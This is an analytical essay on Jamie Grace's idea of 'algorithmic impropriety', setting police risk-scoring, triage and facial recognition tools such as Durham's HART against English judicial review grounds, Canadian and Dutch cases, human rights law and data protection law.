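# Jamie Grace's concept of "algorithmic impropriety" in UK policing

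## What Grace means by algorithmic impropriety

Algorithmic impropriety is Jamie Grace's term for a set of legal faults in how a public body uses an algorithm. He applies it mainly to British police forces, which use software to predict who will offend, where crimes will happen and which cases deserve an investigation. Roughly, a force commits algorithmic impropriety when its use of such software breaks rules that courts already enforce against officials, which cover fair procedure, bias and open-minded decisions. Grace also includes breaches of the statutes on human rights, data protection and equality.

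Grace is a senior lecturer at Sheffield Hallam University who specialises in public law, the law that governs what the state may do. In 2018 he co-wrote ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police use of algorithms. According to his university staff page, *Doctor Jamie Grace*, he is also vice-chair of the ethics committee that the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner set up to examine the force's data projects. He has helped to scrutinise some of the tools he writes about.

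Grace developed the idea over several papers. In the first, *Intelligence, policing and the use of algorithmic analysis* (2016), he and Marion Oswald, an academic lawyer then at the University of Winchester, tried to find out how many forces had such software. He set out the concept in *'Algorithmic impropriety' in UK policing?* (2019) and applied it to London and the West Midlands in *'Algorithmic Impropriety' in UK Policing Contexts* (2021). He returned to the subject in *Exploring algorithmic justice for policing data analytics in the United Kingdom* (2023).

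### Judicial review and the phrase Grace borrowed

Judicial review is the procedure by which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. Lord Roskill, a judge in the case from which Grace takes his phrase, adopted an earlier judge's description of judicial review as "a review of the manner in which the decision was made". The court does not ask whether the decision was the best one, or even a good one. A claimant who wins often gets only a fresh decision, and the body may lawfully reach the same result again.

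That case is the House of Lords' *In re the Council of Civil Service Unions and others* (1984), which lawyers call GCHQ and usually cite from the 1985 law reports. In December 1983 Margaret Thatcher, acting as Minister for the Civil Service, barred staff at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ from belonging to national trade unions without consulting anyone. The unions challenged the lack of consultation in court and lost, because the Law Lords held that national security came first.

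In his judgment, Lord Diplock grouped the grounds of judicial review into three categories that lawyers have used ever since. "Illegality" means that the decision-maker misunderstood or failed to follow the law that defines its powers. "Irrationality" means that the decision was so outrageous that no sensible person could have reached it. "Procedural impropriety" means that the body reached its decision by an unfair procedure. Diplock preferred this term to the older "natural justice" because he also wanted to cover a tribunal that breaks a procedural rule in its own statute, even where nobody suffers an injustice. He added that how much procedure fairness demands depends on the subject and circumstances of the decision.

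Grace's term "algorithmic impropriety" changes one word of Diplock's "procedural impropriety", but Grace's concept covers more than procedure. It includes the fettering of discretion, where an official applies a rule or a tool's output so rigidly that the individual case gets no real consideration. It also includes the failure to take relevant information into account. Both belong under Diplock's first head, illegality, and Grace accepts that fettering is not traditionally connected with procedural impropriety.

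### The tools, and the attempts to count them

The tools Grace discusses produce different kinds of output. Some give a risk score or grade for a named person. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) predicts how likely someone in custody is to reoffend, so that officers can steer lower-risk offenders towards a programme outside the courts. West Midlands Police planned a model that would search the records of nearly half a million known offenders for about 8,000 "High Harm Offenders". Hotspot software such as PredPol maps the places where it predicts crime, to help police plan patrols. Case triage software, such as Kent Police's EBIT system, recommends whether to pursue or shelve a reported crime. Facial recognition alerts police when a face in a crowd resembles one on a police list. South Wales Police admitted to a high rate of false alerts after using it at the 2017 Champions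 League final in Cardiff.

Grace objects to the unlawful use of algorithms by the police, but does not want the police to give them up. In 2019 he wrote that machine learning could cut through human bias and "gut feeling". He also said the criticism of Durham for using commercial marketing data in HART was perhaps overblown, since more accurate decisions might be worth the compromise.

In 2016, nobody outside the police knew how much forces were using algorithmic analysis, lawfully or otherwise. That February, Oswald and Grace sent a standard freedom of information request to every force in the UK, including specialist forces such as the British Transport Police. They received 43 responses covering 45 forces. In six of the responses (14%), forces reported some algorithmic or computational analysis of intelligence. Because Warwickshire and West Mercia answered jointly, those six responses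 covered seven forces, six in England and Wales plus the Police Service of Northern Ireland.

The figure could be too low, because some forces did not reply and others withheld information under the exemptions for policing and national security. The request also asked about the analysis of "intelligence", a word with no settled meaning in policing, and several forces answered about crime records instead. For example, Oswald and Grace name Kent Police in the same article as a user of PredPol, which runs on recorded crime, yet Kent is not among the forces that said yes. The figure could also be too high, because one of the six positive answers described "macros" for picking out themes and key words, which is far from machine learning. The answers gave little detail. Forces wrote of "assessing risk" or linking records without naming the crimes or schemes involved, and three of the six did not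 say who had built their algorithms.

Two years later the campaign group Liberty, also using freedom of information requests, found 14 forces with such tools. Grace took the two results as a sign that the practice was spreading. It probably was, but different people ran the two surveys, and part of the rise may come from differences in what they asked.

A decade after the first survey, Oswald co-wrote *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Kotsoglou, McClory-Tiarks and Oswald, 2025). It reports that police forces often adopt systems separately, which is one reason why no single body had a list. The finished map, announced in Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026), includes 70 AI tools in use, on trial or in development. That figure is not comparable with the earlier counts, which rose from six to 14 police forces, because it counts tools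 across the whole criminal justice system.

A count of forces also gives little sense of scale. Avon and Somerset was one of the forces that said yes in 2016. Cardoso (2026) reports in *Police use of AI*, an article for Liberty, that the force and Bristol City Council built a database holding information on more than 90% of Bristol's population and used it to give risk scores to adults and children. They dropped two of the models after years of use because the scores were inaccurate, and they had not told the public about any of this.

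### Why Grace turned to the common law

By 2019 Grace was writing about a growing set of tools that almost no law dealt with directly. Neither the UK courts nor the European Court of Human Rights had ruled on machine learning in "high stakes public sector decision-making", a phrase Grace borrows from Michael Veale and colleagues. A lawyer advising someone with a bad risk score could cite the right to private life or to a fair hearing, but could not confidently predict how a judge would apply either right.

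Grace wanted standards that police forces have a duty to follow, and he thought the obvious alternative, the many existing ethical codes, was weaker. He cites with approval the Council of Europe's view that ordinary law may regulate algorithms better than non-binding frameworks and self-regulation. This preference is a little awkward because Grace co-wrote ALGO-CARE, which is itself a non-binding checklist. But the two approaches can coexist, because a force that follows a good checklist is less likely to lose in court.

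That left the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. It had no ruling on police algorithms either, so the shortage of precedent alone does not favour it over human rights law. But it had decades of decisions about how officials must behave when they exercise power over individuals. It also had wider reach in one respect, and here Grace relies on the administrative lawyer Timothy Endicott, who explains that the Strasbourg court requires due process only of judicial decisions, while the common law demands fair procedure from administrators as well. A custody officer using a risk score counts as an administrator. Grace also saw a gap in the debate, because two campaigning organisations, Privacy International and Article 19, gave little attention to common law fairness when they listed the existing bodies of law and ethics that bear on AI.

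Grace credits two scholars who had already looked to administrative law. Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, argued that "old" administrative law, interpreted for a new setting, could guide the scientists and officials who build and use these tools as well as the lawyers. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, observed that nobody clearly understood how English administrative law would apply to automated decisions. She combined it with data protection law and a technical account of machine learning to work out what a court should ask. Grace used the draft she posted in 2018, and some of the cases in her article also appear in his, including the leading decision on fettering. Oswald and Cobbe wrote about the public sector at large, while Grace focuses on policing, introduces the term "algorithmic impropriety", and sorts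 the problems into three faults.

Grace calls the first fault decisional opacity, which means that the people affected cannot follow how a tool reached its output. Data inequality occurs when a tool learns from records skewed by past unequal treatment. Accuracy bias arises because designers choose which kind of error a tool will make more often, and so who bears the consequences.

### A new ground of review, or a label?

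The 2019 article is unclear about what kind of thing algorithmic impropriety is. On the first page, Grace writes that he is "not, per se, calling for" the courts to recognise an additional ground of judicial review. He instead uses the term for a combination of existing grounds, within "a bundle of accountability standards" that also draws on other areas of law. Four pages later, he promises to summarise the arguments for a "supplementary ground of review" called algorithmic impropriety. Elsewhere he calls it a "developing doctrine", a "parallel concept", a "standard" and an "amalgam".

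Suppose a force uses a risk tool that its officers can only partly explain. The tool was trained on arrest records with some racial skew, and the force tuned it to overestimate risk. But the officers still make their own decisions, and the force has published a summary of how the tool works and assessed its effect on equality. If algorithmic impropriety is only a label for established grounds, such as bias or fettering, a claimant has to win on at least one of them, and arguments that narrowly fail separately can't succeed together. If it is a ground in its own right, a judge could weigh the faults together and hold the use of the tool unlawful even though no established ground would be enough alone.

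The second reading would give claimants more, and the law leaves room for it. In GCHQ, Lord Diplock said that case-by-case development might "add further grounds" to the three he listed. He was thinking of proportionality, a principle he knew from other European legal systems. There is also a reasonable case for a new ground, because renaming the old ones will not help much if the methods of judicial review do not suit automated decisions. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, examined whether they do in a speech on automated government, where he pointed out that administrative law developed to supervise human officials.

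But a new ground of review needs a test. The test would have to settle how opaque a tool can be, how much skew in the records makes it unlawful, and whether the claimant must prove the skew or the force must disprove it. Grace's article doesn't answer these questions, so a judge who recognised the ground would have to invent the answers. A court would have far less to decide if the term is only a label for existing grounds. Lawyers routinely plead several grounds together, and on this reading Grace is telling them which ones to look for when an algorithm is involved.

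The article as a whole is better read as using "algorithmic impropriety" as a label than as proposing a supplementary ground. Grace never sets out such a ground. He says that he is looking for legal solutions that already exist, and in the conclusion he offers an "amalgam" of existing common law grounds to reinforce human rights and data protection claims.

The 2021 chapter supports the same reading. In it, Grace quotes his own definition but inserts "[a breach of]" before the combination of grounds. This corrects the original wording, which defined the impropriety as the set of legal standards itself and cannot have been what he meant. He adds that one of the three faults can be enough, and he no longer mentions a supplementary ground. Where he does call for new law, he asks Parliament to make it through a Predictive Policing (Technology) Bill.

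Grace's restated definition describes the term as a way of "calling out" the misuse *or* unlawfulness of a machine learning tool. These are different charges, since a force can use a tool badly without breaking the law. Read strictly, the definition also excludes one of the chapter's two case studies, the Gangs Matrix, because it covers only machine learning tools. Grace acknowledges that the Matrix, the Metropolitan Police's list of suspected gang members graded red, amber or green, was a scoring system with no machine learning in it.

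These unresolved points matter less in court than they might, because a judge would have to rule only on the grounds that the term "algorithmic impropriety" covers, not on the term itself. The argument then depends on whether opacity, skewed data and a deliberate preference for one kind of error each amount to something the common law already forbids.

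## The three faults and the common law grounds against them

### Decisional opacity

A tool can be opaque even when nobody hides how it works. Statisticians at Cambridge built HART with Durham Constabulary from about 104,000 custody records covering 2008 to 2012. The model uses 34 pieces of information about a suspect, mostly criminal history, to forecast a high, moderate or low risk of reoffending. According to *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), it contains more than 4.2 million decision points, each dependent on the ones before it. Even if Durham published all of them, a suspect would understand little more about their forecast.

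Other tools are opaque because their owners keep the workings secret, or because the police barely mention them, so people cannot dispute scores they do not know about. Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* describes at least 23 models at Avon and Somerset Police, which predicted burglary, missed court dates and domestic abuse, among other things.

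Grace's main common law ground against opacity is natural justice. In *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964), the House of Lords ruled for a chief constable whose police authority had sacked him without a hearing. Lord Hodson picked out three features of natural justice: an unbiased tribunal, notice of charges of misconduct, and the right to be heard in answer to them. Grace matches each feature to a problem with police tools. Designers choose which errors a tool will favour, forces may not tell people that a tool influenced a decision, and people struggle to answer a forecast they cannot see or understand.

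The match is imperfect because a risk score is not a charge of misconduct. Lord Diplock also said in GCHQ that fairness varies with context, so Grace expects a court to begin by asking how much the algorithm influenced the outcome. In Durham its influence could be considerable, because a moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for the force's out-of-court programme, so a high one could lead to prosecution. A full hearing before a judge, which the force might cite in its defence, comes too late to restore a prosecuted suspect's chance of avoiding prosecution.

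The duty to give reasons adds less than one might hope, because English common law imposes no general duty of this kind. Courts will require reasons where fairness demands them, but Grace calls the standard "most flexible". His 2021 chapter suggests that forces could partly meet it by telling communities about a tool in advance. That would help, but a general notice doesn't explain why a particular person scored high. A court could reasonably ask for the gist: which records the tool used, what it forecast, and how often such forecasts turn out wrong. It would be unlikely to ask for 4.2 million decision points. Automation might even make decisions easier to explain. An officer's hunch leaves no audit trail, whereas Sales (2023) notes in *Information Law and Automated Governance* that engineers can program a system to leave a good one.

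The best defence for the police comes from a US case, *Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin defendant argued that a judge had denied him due process by sentencing him with the help of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose owner kept its workings and weightings confidential. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, because the score had not determined the sentence and the judge had kept enough discretion. Grace thinks UK courts would readily reason the same way.

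They might, but the reasoning does not fully answer the complaint. It establishes that a human made the decision, but not that the defendant could respond to the material that human relied on. An official who has read a damaging witness statement cannot usually keep it from the person concerned because it was only one factor among several, and it is not obvious why a damaging score should be different. The natural justice argument therefore has force where the police conceal a tool or its results, but much less where they explain what they can about a complicated tool.

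### When officers always follow the advice

Grace answers the "advisory only" defence by arguing that if officers follow a tool every time, its advice has become a rule and they have fettered their discretion. The leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* [1971], allows a public body to have a firm policy as long as it remains willing to listen to "someone with something new to say". The company lost because officials had listened to it before deciding to keep to their policy. A police force can therefore follow its tool very often without breaking the law.

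The worry is automation bias, the tendency of people to approve whatever a machine recommends. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) examines it as a problem for the courts, since many government systems leave the final decision to a person. Durham's official position was that this would not happen. According to the summary of the 2018 study, which Grace co-wrote, custody officers "will long retain their discretion" and the model will not fetter their options. This is a prediction about how officers will behave, and a year later Grace warned that such predictions can fail.

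A claimant would have to prove more than a high rate of agreement between officers and the tool, because they may agree when both are right. Stronger evidence would be that officers' judgments had drifted towards the tool's since its introduction, or that officers hardly ever departed from a score even when they knew something the tool did not. Written reasons that merely repeat the score would also help, as would a policy that requires officers to justify departing from the score but never agreeing with it. The clearest evidence would be a single case in which a suspect offered new information and the officer refused to consider it because of the score. That would breach the rule in *British Oxygen* even if the officer's colleagues exercised independent judgment.

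Durham required custody officers to make their own forecast whenever they used the tool, and Oswald and colleagues report that the officer's forecast matched the tool's only 55.5% of the time. Officers tended to avoid the extremes and forecast moderate risk in 61.4% of cases. The force could fairly cite this as evidence of independent judgment, but the data don't show how often an officer who privately disagreed with the tool still treated the suspect as the tool suggested.

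Grace's fettering argument is sound law, but most claimants would find it very hard to prove, because the police hold almost all the relevant evidence and judicial review rarely involves questioning witnesses. *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State* treats proof as part of a larger question, which is whether judicial review can remain effective as government automates.

### Data inequality

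Police records show whom the police have dealt with as well as who has offended. Amnesty International UK reports that in the year to March 2023 police made 24.5 stops and searches for every 1,000 Black people and 5.9 for every 1,000 white people. It adds that 69% of stops led to no further action. A tool trained on records of stops or arrests will pick up some of this pattern and may treat it as a pattern of criminality.

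It may then strengthen the pattern. HART at first used postcodes, together with postcode profiles that Durham bought from the data company Experian. Fair Trials, a campaign group, quotes a 2017 study of the tool that warned of a "feedback loop" in which the police respond to forecasts by concentrating on high-risk postcodes, bring in more people from them, and so create new records that appear to confirm the forecasts.

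How bad this is depends on which records a force uses. The ethics committee Grace sits on asked West Midlands Police how it would guard against bias towards Black offenders in a tool that drew on up to 20 years of data. The force's Data Lab replied that it profiled only people with charges or convictions, though the model might also use police intelligence about them. This restriction is an improvement because a conviction requires much more than an officer's suspicion, but using intelligence reports reintroduces some of that suspicion.

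The police can also point out that good evidence of harm is scarce. Grace cites a randomised trial of predictive patrols in the United States by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, who found that the patrols neither raised nor lowered arrest rates for Black and Latino people. The researchers said their analysis did not show whether arrests were already biased. The trial is therefore evidence against the claim that prediction worsens injustice, but prediction may still perpetuate an existing one.

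Grace's common law argument is weakest on skewed records. He says that natural justice and fettering of discretion would still be available as grounds, but he does not explain how skewed records breach either, and most of his proposed challenge relies on statutory discrimination claims. He draws support from New Zealand and Canada.

The New Zealand case is the Waitangi Tribunal's 2005 report on a claim by Tame Hemopo. The tribunal investigates alleged breaches of the 1840 treaty between the Crown and the Māori. Grace says the corrections department used software that overestimated Māori offenders' risk because it relied on a flawed notion of *whānau*, or family, and counted it against them. In the finding he quotes, however, the tribunal criticises "shortcomings" in how the department managed the tool's design, implementation and evaluation, and concludes that the department failed to uphold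 the treaty principle of active protection. That finding concerns process and doesn't establish that the scores were too high. It also depends on a treaty with no British equivalent, as Grace partly concedes when he calls the treaty's values "of immense benefit" to the claim.

The Canadian case is more useful, but Grace's 2019 article leaves out how it ended. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner serving two life sentences, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their designers had developed and tested them on mostly non-Indigenous people. Grace reports that Ewert won in 2015 and lost in 2016, when the Federal Court of Appeal said he had to show that the tools produced, or were likely to produce, false results for Indigenous people. (Grace attributes both rulings to the Court of Appeal, but the trial judge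 made the 2015 one.) Grace concludes that the claim failed on the burden of proof.

Ewert partly won his case. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to "take all reasonable steps" to keep its information about offenders accurate. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might not work properly for Indigenous people. It had researched other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but had done nothing to check the five at issue. Ewert had to prove that the service had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the tools were accurate, not that they were inaccurate. In practice, this meant showing that the service had some reason to doubt them.

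Government lawyers had argued that statistical tests were valuable because they were objective and reduced the bias in clinical judgment. Justice Wagner, for the majority, replied that if such tools are appealing because scientists can validate them, there is all the more reason to require reasonable steps to ensure their accuracy. The court declared that the service had broken the law, and said that it must research the tools' cultural bias if it wanted to keep using them on Indigenous prisoners.

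The 2018 ruling suggests that a British claimant may need to show only that an official ignored a well-founded concern about a tool. The 2016 judgment had required evidence about the tool's errors that usually only its owner could produce. In *Ewert v. Canada*, a commentary on the case, Hill and Wolfe add that such litigation offers a rare view of how prison authorities make these decisions.

But all nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, including his equality claim. His own expert could not say whether the cultural bias was slight or severe, and there was no proof that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The claim he won rested on the wording of a Canadian statute. Two judges disagreed even with that ruling because they thought the statute only required the service to record test scores correctly.

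The closest equivalent in English common law is the duty of inquiry from the *Tameside* case of 1976, which Grace's article does not mention. An official must take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before deciding. A force that had received credible warnings about a tool and never tested it could be in breach. But the duty is weaker than the Canadian one, because judges will normally step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. It is also unclear what a reasonable force would do. Sayer, Polajnar and Spence (2025), in *RUDI*, report that forces have no national guidance on developing algorithms and proceed "in an exploratory manner". Without an accepted standard of testing, it would be hard to fault a force that did a little.

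### Accuracy bias

When designers choose between kinds of error, they are usually trading sensitivity, the share of truly high-risk people a tool flags, against specificity, the share of everyone else it correctly does not flag. If they set a given tool to flag people more readily, it usually catches more future offenders but also flags more people who would not have offended.

In his 2021 chapter, Grace illustrates the problem with an example from the mathematician John Haigh. An airport screens 50 million passengers a year, of whom 50 are terrorists. A terrorist has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping through, and an innocent passenger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being stopped. The screening will almost certainly catch all 50 terrorists, but it will also stop about 500 innocent people. Only about 9% of the people stopped are terrorists. If there were five terrorists, the figure would fall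 to about 1%.

Grace introduces this as a system that puts sensitivity first, but its specificity, at 99.999%, is even higher than its sensitivity, at 99.99%. Most of the people it stops are innocent because terrorists are so rare, rather than because it puts sensitivity first. The example doesn't show that anybody designed the tool unfairly, but it is a good warning to any force that wants to predict rare and serious crimes, because even a very accurate tool will mostly flag the wrong people.

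HART is a better example of a deliberate choice. It uses a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and its builders can set in advance how much weight each type of error gets. Durham's senior officers looked at a series of test models and chose to treat underestimates of risk as worse than overestimates. They set the weights so that the model would make roughly two overestimates for each underestimate. Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, explained in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* that the worst error would be to forecast low risk for someone who turned out to be high risk.

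When researchers tested the model on just under 15,000 custody events from 2013, 62.8% of its forecasts were right. If the two-to-one ratio held, about 250 of every 1,000 forecasts would have overestimated the risk and 125 underestimated it. Although the model was built to favour overestimates, it correctly identified only 52.7% of the people who went on to be high risk. Cambridge also says it was 98% accurate at avoiding the worst error, rating a high-risk person as low risk, so it presumably rated most of those it missed as moderate.

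Grace asks whether a two-to-one ratio is bias in law but does not settle the question. The test for apparent bias, from *Porter v Magill* (2001), is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see "a real possibility" that the decision-maker was biased. Grace identifies *Gillies* (2006) as an obstacle to finding bias. In that case, a doctor on a disability benefits tribunal also examined claimants for the government's benefits agency, and the House of Lords held that bringing specialist knowledge to a decision is not bias. Grace suggests that a court might view an expertly built tool that advises an expert officer the same way.

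*Gillies* helps the police less than it seems to, because it protects a decision-maker who knows a lot, while the objection to HART is that its builders deliberately tilted it against suspects. The police have a better answer in the fact that the tilt applies to every suspect alike. Bias in this area of law normally means an interest in the result, a connection with one side or a closed mind. A general policy of caution is none of these, and the legal system has such policies of its own. Criminal courts, for example, require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they would rather acquit some guilty people than convict innocent ones. Durham's ratio leans against the suspect instead, which people may well dislike, but an informed observer would know that the force adopted it to protect the public and that an officer still made the decision, so the apparent bias argument probably fails.

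If the police also argued that the tool was at least better than officers, that would be no defence to bias, since a judge with a stake in the outcome must stand down however good their judgment is. Sales told his 2023 audience that research had found HART "more accurate than experienced police officers", but the margin was small. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports preliminary results for people taken into custody in 2016 and 2017, in which the tool was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%. Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because keeping it up to date and properly supervised took too many resources.

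Grace also suggests challenging how policymakers arrived at the ratio. Richard Berk and colleagues, whom he quotes at length, weaken this approach by writing that such trade-offs are "matters of values and law, and ultimately, the political process", because judges tend to leave political choices to others. Judges would also struggle to name the correct ratio, because every ratio hurts somebody. The West Midlands ethics committee, for example, praised a tool there for favouring specificity, which spares more people a false label but misses more of the dangerous offenders and so harms their victims.

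### What officers must consider

Before he reaches his three faults, Grace discusses a ground that may fit police tools best. A public body acts unlawfully if it ignores a relevant consideration or relies on an irrelevant one. His example is the 2018 case about John Worboys, the "Black Cab Rapist", whom the Parole Board had decided to release. The High Court found the decision unlawful because the board had not considered information about scores of further alleged offences. The judges could not be confident that the board would have made the same decision with this information. But they refused to call the decision irrational, because assessing risk in such a complex case was "quintessentially a matter of judgment" for the board.

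Grace thinks a tool that searched all the available records might have made the board's decision more accurate. But he also thinks only people can sensitively weigh unproven allegations against the certainty of convictions.

The case can be used more directly against a tool like HART, which drew only on Durham's own records and not on what other forces or the Police National Computer held about a suspect. An officer who knew of serious offences elsewhere but simply followed the score would be making much the same mistake as the Parole Board. Oswald and colleagues give these gaps as one reason why the model could only support a human decision. Keeping a tool with such limited information advisory is a convenient defence, but the law probably also requires it.

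Irrelevant considerations are a harder ground to use. A claimant might argue that a suspect's postcode should have no bearing on how the police treat them, and the force would answer that postcodes help to predict reoffending. Grace cites Timothy Endicott's advice that courts should hesitate to judge what counts as good reasoning where the law neither requires nor forbids considering a particular factor. A judge who followed that advice would probably allow the force to use postcodes.

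The same ground could save part of the argument about accuracy bias. A custody officer who sees the word "high" may not know that the force tuned the tool to overestimate risk, or that more than a third of its forecasts were wrong in testing. That officer would give the score more weight than its makers would, and would lack the information to correct for it. A court could call that a failure to consider something plainly relevant without ruling on whether two to one was the right ratio. A force could also fix the problem easily by telling its officers these facts.

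## Human rights, data protection and equality law

Grace would use statutory claims to supplement the common law grounds of natural justice and fettering, which he does not expect to win a case alone. He would challenge a tool trained on skewed records under Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights (freedom from discrimination), alongside Article 6 (a fair hearing) or Article 8 (private life), and would add the public sector equality duty. In 2019 there were almost no rulings on how judges would treat these arguments. There are now several, though most concern facial recognition rather than risk scores.

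### Private life and clear rules

Under Article 8, the police may interfere with someone's private life only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and necessary for a purpose such as preventing crime. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) restate the established test for the first requirement. The measure must have some basis in domestic law, and people must be able to find that law, understand it and foresee what it could mean for them. The law must not give officials so much discretion that its scope depends on their will. A policy that fails this test breaches Article 8, however good the reasons for it.

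Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, and the Court of Appeal ruled against the force in *Bridges* in 2020. According to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, the court found too few constraints on where officers could use the cameras and whom they could put on a watchlist. The fault lay in the force's rules, not in the technology, so a force could hope to fix it by writing better rules.

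In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition cameras near London Bridge misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker, as his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he would not give his fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the force to court. The force rewrote its policy that September and later paid Thompson a settlement over the old one, so the High Court had only the new version to rule on.

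The new policy allows live facial recognition in three situations, including at crime hotspots. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, explains that the force divides London into hexagons and treats those in the top quarter for crime in each command area as hotspots. The policy also lists five categories of people officers may look for there. In April 2026 the High Court held that these rules were clear enough and dismissed the claim. Thompson said he intended to appeal.

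Grace anticipated the 2026 ruling in his 2023 chapter, where he wrote that *Bridges* "feels permissive" and cited Joe Purshouse and Liz Campbell, who had noticed that the Court of Appeal left room for a tighter internal policy. But the ruling weakens his complaint about decisional opacity, because a force that publishes clear rules on whom it scores, for what purpose and with what consequences could probably satisfy this part of Article 8 even if nobody can explain an individual score.

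In 2020 the District Court of The Hague required more transparency when it ruled against SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined official records to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. It held that the legislation behind SyRI failed to strike the fair balance that Article 8 requires. Grace quotes its reasoning that nobody could check how the system's decision tree was made, so a person it flagged could hardly mount a defence. The court also worried that secrecy could hide unintended discrimination. Grace hoped the UK would adopt a similar standard of transparency.

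So far it has not, at least under Article 8. The Dutch ruling does not bind British judges, and it concerned a system that the state had largely refused to explain even to the court. The outcomes of *Bridges* and the 2026 case did not depend on whether the public could understand how the software matched faces.

### Whether the interference is justified

A police force with clear rules must still justify what it does under them. UK courts use a four-part proportionality test, which Lord Wilson set out in *Quila* (2011). The aim must be important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right. The measure must be rationally connected to that aim, go no further than necessary, and strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests.

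Grace suggests applying the last part of the proportionality test, fair balance, to each piece of data in a tool. The parts on rational connection and necessity look more promising for this. If a force could remove postcodes from its model and lose almost no accuracy, it would struggle to show that it needed them. Grace comes close to this argument in 2021, when he advises designers to screen out data that do little to improve a prediction.

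No court has yet tested whether a police risk score is proportionate. Bridges lost on proportionality in his challenge to police facial recognition, but a passing scan whose data the police delete at once if there is no match is a much smaller intrusion than a score that stays on file. The claimants in the 2026 facial recognition case against the Metropolitan Police did not argue proportionality, so the force's victory doesn't establish that its use of the technology is necessary.

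The leading case on stored intelligence is *Catt v UK*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in January 2019. The police had kept records of an elderly peace campaigner, John Catt, on a database of "domestic extremism". The court found a breach of Article 8, partly because no rule set a definite maximum period for keeping the data. Grace concludes that the police may collect intelligence and analyse it for risk, but that the longer they keep intelligence on a fairly harmless person, the more likely they are to break the law.

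That is a fair reading, although the court gave Catt's records special protection because they revealed his political opinions, an advantage most people on police databases lack. Grace goes too far when he also treats the case as confirming that the common law is a sufficient legal basis for predictive tools. The court was concerned that this basis was vague, but left open whether it was sufficient because it could decide the case on necessity.

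### Hearings, discrimination and victims

Article 6 is less useful to a claimant. It guarantees a fair hearing when someone faces a criminal charge or a dispute over their civil rights, and a score that helps officers choose whom to visit does not determine either. Grace expected public bodies to defend their tools as only advisory.

Grace understates the strength of Article 14. He says a judge would ask whether a discriminatory difference in treatment was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". That test comes from disputes over welfare benefits, where judges give the government a lot of latitude. Where the difference is based on race, courts demand very weighty reasons, which is a much harder test for the police to meet. The claimant's main difficulty is proving that the tool treats one group worse. Jeffrey Ewert's equality claim in Canada failed on the same point.

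Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, also protects victims of crime. In *DSD* (2018), two women attacked by the taxi driver John Worboys sued the Metropolitan Police for failing to investigate him properly. The Supreme Court held that the police have a duty under Article 3 to investigate serious violence by private individuals, and that serious failures in a single investigation can breach it. Grace applies this to case triage software such as Kent Police's EBIT. If a force shelves a serious case on a tool's recommendation, and this proves to be an "egregious error", the victim may have a claim.

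The argument is legally sound but will seldom apply to EBIT, which its developers describe as a process for high-volume crimes. Few of those crimes are serious enough to engage Article 3. The duty to investigate also requires only a proper effort, so the police may close a serious case when they have no realistic line of enquiry left.

But the Worboys investigation shows why triage could be dangerous for the cases that do qualify. Officers failed to connect complaints from different women, each of which looked weak in isolation. A tool that rates each report separately on how likely the police are to solve it could repeat that mistake on a large scale. Human review of any serious case before the force shelves it would be a sensible precaution, provided that the reviewer looks for links to other reports and does not simply approve the recommendation. Victims could also help catch errors if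 they knew about the software, but when Grace looked in 2019, he found no clear information about EBIT on Kent Police's website.

### Can a prediction be inaccurate?

In 2019 Grace thought his most powerful argument under the new Data Protection Act 2018 was about accuracy. A risk score is personal data because it is information about an identifiable person. Section 47(3) of the Act requires a police force to restrict the processing of personal data where "it is not possible to ascertain whether it is accurate or not". When a force predicts that someone will reoffend, nobody can yet ascertain whether the prediction is accurate, so he argued that the force must restrict the score. Grace cites guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, under which this could mean moving the score to a separate system or locking officers out of it.

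Grace anticipates a likely reply that Parliament must have meant predictions to be as accurate as possible and open to revision. In response, he points to the trade-offs that designers build in, and asks whether a court would still call a score accurate if the force had deliberately accepted more errors of one kind.

A bigger problem with the argument is that Grace leaves out the opening condition of section 47(3), that the data subject "contests the accuracy of personal data". A force's duty to restrict scores under the subsection therefore covers only those that somebody disputes. Grace partly acknowledges this in his 2019 article, where he imagines a prediction that someone has challenged. In his later chapters, he drops the condition and presents the subsection as a general bar on using data of uncertain accuracy. The condition matters a great deal in practice because people can't contest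 scores they have never heard of.

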